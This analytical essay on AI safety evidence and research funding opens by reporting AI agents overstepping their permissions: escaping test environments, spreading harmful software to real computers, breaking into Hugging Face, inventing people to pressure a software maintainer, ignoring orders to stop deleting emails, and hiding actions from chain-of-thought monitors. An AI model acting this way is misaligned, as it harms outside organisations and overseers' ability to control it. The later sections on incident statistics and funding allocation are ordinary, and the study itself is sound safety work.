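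The measured rate of AI agents exceeding their permissions can depend heavily on which runs are examined. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks designed to tempt it, which it could not complete without escaping. Anthropic also reviewed 141,006 of its earlier runs from many different tests and found six in which a model had got into other organisations' real systems, or about one in 23,500. The escape rate is roughly 350 times the rate found in the review, but it counts attempts, and the review counted only successes against real targets.

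The rate of one in 23,500 comes from *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. In one of those runs, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ended up on 15 real computers. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the test incorrectly, and the model did have access. In its reasoning, the model noted that the action would be a real attack if the internet was real, then decided that everything was staged.

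IST also describes tests in which AISI recorded 17 unauthorised actions, 15 of them by a Mythos 5 agent. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in had happened at Anthropic and AISI by the time Mills reported that some people at OpenAI regarded it as a one-off. They reasoned that the test was unusual and that the company had since improved its controls. The break-in may well remain the worst case for a while, but The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. A log would be far more useful than another large total if it also recorded the number of runs and whether each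 was a test.

### How closely this resembles the old scenario

One reading of these events, given in IST's title, is that early safety writers were right. Omohundro had expected even a machine with a harmless goal to work around software barriers and gather resources. In July 2026, agents with the narrow goal of passing a test got past barriers, gained access to other people's computers and altered records. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were pursuing whatever access might be useful to the group. This is very close to what Bostrom meant by instrumental convergence.

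The original argument never required a machine to be ambitious or hostile, and Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal was to play chess. People often object that the agents were only trying to finish their tasks, and IST says that they seemed to focus on the task and not on any broader goal, but this is a weak objection to that argument.

The incidents also differ from the scenario in that the agents' goals seem to have lasted no longer than their tasks. When many of the agents stopped running on 12 July, the attack faded, and some that later lost access to Hugging Face wrote that they would wait for it to come back. The agent that ignored orders to stop deleting emails comes closer to a machine that resists interruption, though it may just have processed the orders badly. Nothing in these accounts shows an agent building up power over months for a purpose of its own, which takeover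 stories depend on.

The other reading is that these were ordinary engineering failures, which words such as "swarm" and "scheming" can make sound more mysterious than they were. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and a lot of time. It connected supposedly separate agents to a shared system that did not keep them apart, switched off safeguards and did not monitor the results. Ward writes that "Nothing malfunctioned" in the chess experiment, because the models pursued their assigned goal through an opening that someone had left. IST found that in every incident it examined, some safety filters were off, nobody was watching in real time, and there was a way to reach the internet.

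OpenAI's later tests support this reading. When OpenAI gave models the standard instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the company's systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A failure that normal precautions reduce this much doesn't look like an unstoppable drive.

The two readings mostly explain different parts of the same events. Poor security explains why the agents were able to get out, but not why they tried. An ordinary program on a badly protected network doesn't look for a way into another company. That behaviour came from training. OpenAI found that agents probed its systems increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then rewarded them for it, which is the same process that produced the circling boat.

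If these are engineering failures, better tasks, scoring and monitoring should keep misbehaviour low even as models improve. Gray Swan's low rates for the newest OpenAI models fit this prediction. If the older argument is right, more capable models should keep finding routes that their developers did not think of, and each fix should work for less time than the last. AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra fit that prediction. A year of results from the same tests on successive models would be more informative than either finding.

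### Whether safety research helped

Safety research did little to stop the July break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face caught the agents with its own security systems, some of which used AI, and OpenAI's first alert came from ordinary cybersecurity monitoring. In AISI's worst case, a careful human maintainer prevented the harm.

Alignment researchers had already developed monitors that might have caught the agents sooner by reading their chain of thought and flagging signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. This kind of monitoring also depends on models continuing to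 write down what they are doing. METR noted that the agents tried to disguise their actions but not their reasoning, and future models may be harder to monitor this way.

Safety research was more useful afterwards. METR and Redwood had spent years studying how models might evade control, and within a month they could explain what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI then changed its training to reward models for stopping when a task is broken. It now requires monitoring for all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. People who thought the agents were just stealing answers might have protected the answers and left the broken tasks in place.

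But safety testing also helped cause the incidents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they needed, and testers switch safeguards off to see a model's full ability. Ward argues that nobody should let an AI system break the law to measure how far it will go. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra more safely by having other models simulate the entire environment, so that no action could reach a real computer. But a model may behave differently if it notices that its environment is fake.

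Research on these failures was a small part of the field before they became common. Very few of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro examined were mainly about deception and scheming, although work on reward hacking could appear under other headings. Even the evidence available in 2016 justified studying reward hacking more than the field did. It was easy to reproduce, it appeared in many unrelated systems, and there was clear reason to expect it to get worse as systems became better at finding loopholes. The case for studying scheming was weaker at that time because it rested mostly on argument, but the work needed a long lead time, and it produced some of the methods that investigators used in 2026. By then, OpenAI's most damaging omission was practical. It had monitors for this kind of behaviour but did not run them on the agents most likely to need them.

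## How to divide research attention among AI failures

Funders of AI safety research have to divide limited budgets among very different kinds of failures. This table compares six of them. The ratings for vividness and detection are rough judgments, because nobody has measured either.

| Failure | Vividness | Research attention | Recorded frequency | Severity | Ease of detection | Warning before harm |
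|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that seeks lasting power | Very high | Small at first, growing since 2015 | Under 1% of incidents by January 2025 | Possibly extinction | Unknown, since a capable system might hide it | Yes, by many years |
| False accusations by government and police software | Low | Mostly from fairness researchers | Few entries, but over 470,000 people | Debt, jail and some linked deaths | Easy for anyone who checks a few cases | Yes, from government lawyers |
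| Deepfake fraud and sexual images | High | Mostly on detecting fakes | High | Large losses or lasting distress | Fraud usually comes out, fake nudes often don't | Partly, since abuse began in 2017 |
| Chatbots that harm distressed users | Low until the lawsuits | Little before 2025 | Few entries, dozens of lawsuits | Up to death | Hard, because conversations are private | Yes, since 1976 |
| Help with biological weapons | Very high | Heavy at a few companies, light elsewhere | No known attack | Possibly millions of deaths | Easy to notice an attack, harder to trace AI's part | Yes, and no known harm yet |
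| Agents that cheat or exceed permissions | Low until July 2026 | Small until recently | Thousands of user reports | Mostly minor so far | Easy for deleted files, hard for cheating | Yes, since 2016 |

In all six cases, somebody described the danger before most of the harm happened. Usually the people who could have acted did not know of the warning, doubted it or had reasons to ignore it. Six cases can't show that this is a general rule, especially since a failure with a long written history is easier to study than one that took everybody by surprise.

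The cases differ most in how well their recorded frequency reflects their importance. Deepfakes have the most entries, false accusations may have harmed the most people, and biological weapons rank last on both measures but could do more harm than all the rest. A funder's ranking of the failures will therefore depend on the measure used.

### From recorded cases to the next dollar

A better method starts by correcting the count for cases that never reach a database:

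true events = recorded events ÷ chance that an event is recorded

Researchers can sometimes measure the chance that an incident gets reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. At that rate, 9,100 reports would mean about 10,000 collisions. Nobody has a similar figure for most AI failures.

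Two separate lists of the same harm can be used to estimate the total number of cases. If hospitals know of 200 cases and courts know of 100, and 10 cases appear on both lists, then the courts have found 5% of the hospitals' cases. If they have also found 5% of all cases, the total is 100 ÷ 0.05, or 2,000. This works only if a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. AI incident databases don't meet this condition because they draw on the same news stories, which makes their overlap too large and would make the estimated total too low.

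The next step is to multiply the number of events by the average harm of each, measured in money, years of healthy life or another common unit. The average has to include the rare terrible cases. If 999 out of 1,000 events cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $1,010.

The result is the size of the problem, but a funder needs to know what more work would achieve:

harm prevented = expected harm a year × share that the extra work would prevent × years in which it has an effect

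Here is the whole calculation for two imaginary failures over ten years. All the inputs are invented.

| | Wrong charges on bills | Collapse of a payments system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded events a year | 200 | 0 |
| Chance that an event is recorded | 0.01% | 100% |
| Estimated events a year | 2,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Cost of each | $500 | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm a year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
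| Share that an extra $10 million of research would prevent | 0.5% | 2% |
| Years before the research has an effect | 1 | 5 |
| Harm prevented over ten years | $45 million | $100 million |

The two failures have the same expected harm, but the extra money prevents more than twice as much of it when spent on the payments system. That conclusion depends on two uncertain estimates. The first is the one in 1,000 annual chance of a collapse, which has to come from somebody's judgment because no collapse has been recorded. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the research prevents only $10 million of harm. The two projects prevent equal harm if the chance is about one in 2,200. The second estimate is the share of wrong charges that databases catch. If they catch 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the billing research prevents only $4.5 million of harm.

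The funder shouldn't give everything to the project with the highest estimated benefit, because the first money spent on a problem usually pays for the easiest improvements. Suppose each doubling of spending on a problem prevents the same further amount of harm, *w*. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to *w*/*x*, where *x* is the amount already spent. Moving money between problems helps until *w*/*x* is the same for all of them, so each should get a share of the budget in proportion to its *w*. If *w* is $45 million for bills and $100 million for the payments system, bills should get 31% and the payments system 69%. If a collapse of the payments system is ten times less likely, its *w* falls to $10 million, and the shares become 82% and 18%. A tenfold error changes the split a lot, but both problems still get some funding.

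The six real failures differ at least as much in how much harm research could prevent as in how severe they are. More AI research would have prevented little of the harm from benefit systems, but a launch test for sycophancy could have worked within weeks. Reliable ways to tell whether a model is hiding its aims may take many years to develop, so people who think they will need them have reason to start early.

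It also matters whether the funder is moving money or people, because people's skills may not transfer. A specialist in the inner workings of language models, for example, might add very little to a fraud investigation.

### What a clean record can rule out

A record with no cases still contains some information. If events happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly *k* events in *n* years:

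P(k events) = (λn)ᵏ × e^(−λn) ÷ k!

For no events, *k* is 0 and the formula shrinks to e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability at 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no events in *n* trials, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons. After 300 operations without a particular complication, its risk could still be as high as one in 100.

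After five years without a disaster, the upper limit on the rate is 3/5, or 0.6 disasters a year, so the record is still compatible with an average of one every 20 months. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without a disaster.

The limit is not an estimate of the rate, since the same five years are just as compatible with one disaster in a million years. The same problem arises with drug side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance tells companies not to use voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. If a side effect appeared only after the drug went on sale, companies use 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients in the trials. As a result, a side effect nobody saw in the trials can look more common than it is.

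A count of zero is also weaker evidence when the search was less thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people say they have had no burglary with one where only 10% of people have answered. If each event has a chance *d* of being recorded, the limit rises to 3/(*dn*). With five years of records and a 10% chance of recording, the limit is six events a year. This correction matters little for a pandemic, which everyone would notice, but it matters a great deal for a model whose misbehavior inside a company could go unnoticed.

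The bigger difficulty with AI is that the rate isn't constant. If people use a system twice as much each year while the risk per use stays the same, total use over five years is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 1.94, times the fifth year's use. Five years without an event are then consistent with a rate of up to 3 ÷ 1.94, or about 1.55, events in the fifth year and 3.1 in the sixth. The sixth-year limit is about five times the one from the simple formula.

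New abilities make the record even less useful. If a model released in June can do something no earlier model could, by December *n* is only half a year. Better safeguards can also lower the risk from one model to the next.

### Spending in fields with better data

Medicine has much better figures on harm than AI safety, but its research funding is only loosely related to harm. In 1999 Gross and colleagues compared the burden of 29 diseases with what the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent on each. Funding had no clear relation to the number of people with a disease and a weak relation to the number of deaths. The best predictor was the number of healthy years lost to early death or disability, which explained 39% of the variation in NIH funding.

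Congress had meanwhile asked for a review of NIH priorities, and the reviewers recommended giving more weight to the burden of disease. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the comparison with 2006 funding and found that burden now explained 33% of the variation in funding. The last column of this table divides the funding by the years lost.

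| Condition | NIH funding, 2006 | Healthy years lost in North America, 2004 | Funding per year lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | $2,902 million | 583,000 | $4,980 |
| Breast cancer | $718 million | 684,000 | $1,050 |
| Depression | $335 million | 4,564,000 | $73 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | $67 million | 1,647,000 | $41 |

Diseases with more publicity tended to get more research funding. On its own, the number of newspaper articles about a disease explained 14% of the variation in funding, the number of television reports 17% and the income of its charities 24%. When Gillum and colleagues combined the measures, only disease burden and charity income still helped to predict funding, and together they explained 41% of the variation. Publicity may attract research money, but well-funded research also produces news, so these figures can't show which came first.

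A low figure in the last column doesn't prove that a disease deserved more money, because the table doesn't show what an extra dollar would have achieved. AIDS research had produced effective drugs, which is partly why Americans were losing fewer years to the disease by 2004. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) notes that this research also led to similar treatments for hepatitis C.

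Carter and Gevorkian extended the comparison to 2019. With HIV left out, healthy years lost explained only about 13% of the variation in funding on average. The match may not have become much worse since the earlier studies, because Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme cases, and Carter and Gevorkian did not. They suggest that habit explains part of the poor match, since most diseases got about the same share of funding in 2019 as ten years earlier. Politics also played a part. In 2016 the government increased spending on Alzheimer's disease by about 5% of the whole NIH budget, and some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's in proposals that had little to do with it.

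AI funders should expect similar behaviour when a failure becomes fashionable. The poor match between AI research and AI incidents also looks less peculiar when compared with medicine, where lung disease gets little money for its own reasons, so such a mismatch can arise without the influence of science fiction.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to rank environmental problems by risk instead of publicity. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 problems for a report called *Unfinished Business*. They separately rated the risks of cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and harm to welfare, such as property damage. The report then compared the ratings with opinion polls (EPA, 1987).

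| Problem | Public ranking, out of 15 | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Medium to low |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Global warming | 15 | High for ecosystems and welfare |

The agency's priorities were closer to the polls than to its own experts' ratings. It spent several billion dollars a year cleaning up waste and several million on indoor air pollution and climate change.

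Global warming came last in the polls, and EPA thought this was partly because its effects lay in the future and were hard to imagine. A toxic waste dump was much easier to picture, and somebody was to blame for it. People underrated a risk to the entire world because it wasn't vivid. This case is relevant to anyone trying to correct for exciting stories about AI, since discounting everything that hadn't happened yet would have made people underrate global warming even more.

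The experts' ratings had weaknesses too. The experts worked from incomplete data and left out things that matter to the public, such as whether people choose to take a risk and whether it falls on them fairly. They also rated only the risk that remained under existing controls. A waste site might have rated low because the agency had spent so much on it, a point the report itself made, according to the environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News. Similarly, a chatbot may never have helped anyone build a weapon because its filters were on.

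Three years later, the agency's scientific advisers reviewed the exercise. Their first recommendation, in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), was to direct effort towards the greatest opportunities for reducing risk. These don't always lie with the greatest risks. A large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve some research, but it doesn't deserve most of the budget.

### Whether small accidents predict large ones

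Serious accidents are often too rare to count, so safety engineers also count near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. It also cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and under 1% did major harm. If such ratios were stable, researchers could estimate the number of disasters by counting small mistakes.

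A fall in small events predicts a fall in large ones only when both have the same causes. A pilot who mishears an instruction usually comes to no harm but occasionally hits another aircraft, so fewer misheard instructions should mean fewer collisions. Other measures prevent only the small events, as levees stop minor floods but not the largest ones. If a year has 300 near misses and one accident, and a new checklist then prevents 90% of the near misses but doesn't address the cause of the accident, the next year will have 30 near misses and one accident. Anyone judging safety by near misses would wrongly conclude that everyone was ten times safer.

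The nuclear industry avoids this problem by weighing events instead of just counting them. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, set up a programme to do this in 1979, shortly after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island. Experts had recommended a similar programme the year before.

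For each event, analysts calculate the probability that other failures would have combined with it to damage the reactor core. Suppose a pump stops, and the core is safe unless two backups also fail, each of which independently fails one time in 1,000. The probability of damage is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is the NRC's threshold for calling an event a *precursor*. If one of the backups was already out of action for repairs, the probability rises to one in 1,000. A thousand pump failures of the first kind are about as worrying as one of the second.

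Most reported events turn out to be minor. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 event reports from nuclear plants in 2024. Staff screened out 141 of them and analysed the other 24 as possible precursors.

The programme also allows a small test of whether the number of serious events rises and falls with the number of minor ones. In 2020 the number of event reports fell again, to a historic low. But NRC found six precursors that year, up from three in 2019, and four of them had a probability of core damage of at least one in 100,000, after three years with none that serious. Four events are too few to prove much, and none came close to a meltdown. Still, anyone watching only the number of reports would have concluded that 2020 was an unusually safe year.

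Small AI failures probably predict large ones within some kinds of failure, but not across different kinds. An invented court citation is almost no evidence about the risk of biological weapons. Cheating on a test is better evidence that a model might break into other computers, because training can reward both for the same reason. Anthropic's research on cheating supports this link.

AI researchers can't yet do the calculation used for nuclear plants. It relies on a known set of pumps and valves with measured failure rates, and nobody has a comparable account of how an AI agent might cause a disaster. Researchers could still record which protections were left when an incident ended. If a coding agent deletes a folder that has a backup, an ordinary precaution has prevented permanent loss. When an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, the last protection was one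 volunteer who refused it.

### Proposals for better evidence

Confidential reporting has worked well in aviation. Pilots and other staff send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. American railways copied it, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* doubts that AI developers would be keener to join than the railways were, because they compete fiercely and already withhold a lot of information about their models.

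The main objection is that if the law keeps companies' reports out of lawsuits to encourage honesty, injured people may lose evidence. Protection does seem to encourage reporting, since 72% of doctors in one survey said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. A law could protect the report but leave the original records open to the courts, though companies might then keep fewer records.

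McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, because they already collect and share information about software vulnerabilities, and doing so is less controversial. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security would help with agents that break into computers, but it would miss a chatbot that makes a user's delusions worse.

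Compulsory reporting does not rely on volunteers, and some evidence suggests that it changes behaviour. One study found that when American states required companies to report data breaches to state lawyers, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. But some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. In the states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. A reporting law for AI would also need careful definitions, because a harmful conversation is much harder to define than a stolen file.

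Any report depends on someone noticing that something went wrong. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to see records of how people use AI systems. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The records would include what the system did at each step and which version of the model did it, so that researchers could trace a harm to a particular change. Companies would get some legal protection in return, much as banks do when they report suspicious payments.

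Many people would object that they never agreed to let researchers read what they told a chatbot about their marriage or health. For some of the data, Strauss and colleagues propose *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that the results barely depend on any one person. The noise has little effect on a finding about a million users, but it can hide a harm that affects twenty. To study the rarest and most serious harms, researchers would probably have to work inside the AI company, which would then have some control over what they see.

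Random sampling would supply what incident databases most obviously lack. Reviewers would pick conversations or agent tasks at random, whether or not anyone had complained, and judge whether each went wrong. If they found 100 failures in 10,000 tasks, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.2 percentage points

The same sample could help correct incident counts. If we estimated from it that two million harmful errors happen a year, and the databases listed 200, the chance that a harmful error is recorded would be 0.01%.

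Random sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. A failure that happens in one task in a million would almost certainly not appear in a sample of 10,000, and it would take about three million tasks without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Reviewers can do better by checking a larger share of suspicious tasks. Suppose a filter flags 100,000 of ten million tasks, and reviewers check 5,000 flagged tasks and 5,000 others, chosen at random within each group. Each flagged task they check represents 20 tasks and each unflagged one represents 1,980, so they can still estimate the overall rate. They will learn little about rare failures that the filter misses, and they can't see what users do after closing the app.

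None of these proposals would produce much evidence about failures that haven't happened. A funder who relies on recorded failures will therefore give them nothing, even if the research takes a long time. One answer is to reserve part of the budget for unrecorded risks, including slow and undramatic ones such as the loss of skills. Otherwise the money will probably go to the risks that make the best stories, and the next problem like global warming will again get the lowest priority.

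The strongest reason to doubt a reserved share is that stories can shape risk estimates as well as the choice of research topics. If a scenario ends with the death of all eight billion people, a chance of one in a million a year means 8,000 expected deaths a year. Someone who finds the scenario a little more convincing might say one in 100,000, which adds 72,000 expected deaths a year without any new evidence. Strauss and colleagues trace part of this thinking to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. Stories can also distort severity estimates for everyday harm, since one terrible case in the news may shape what people think a typical case is like, but those estimates can be corrected with a random sample.

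A fixed share for unrecorded risks limits the damage, because a more frightening story can then draw attention only from other unrecorded risks. Funders can also ask applicants to say in advance what result would make them less worried, and prefer projects that could produce it. The laboratory trial of AI help for novices shows that researchers can get such a result without waiting for an attack, since its findings were far less alarming than forecasters had expected.

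No calculation can settle how large the reserved share should be. In the payments system example, the best share was 69% or 18%, depending on a probability that nobody could measure. A funder could start somewhere in that range and review the figure every two years. The share should rise if trials and near misses show that the danger is getting closer, and fall if several generations of more capable models don't show the early signs that the argument predicts.
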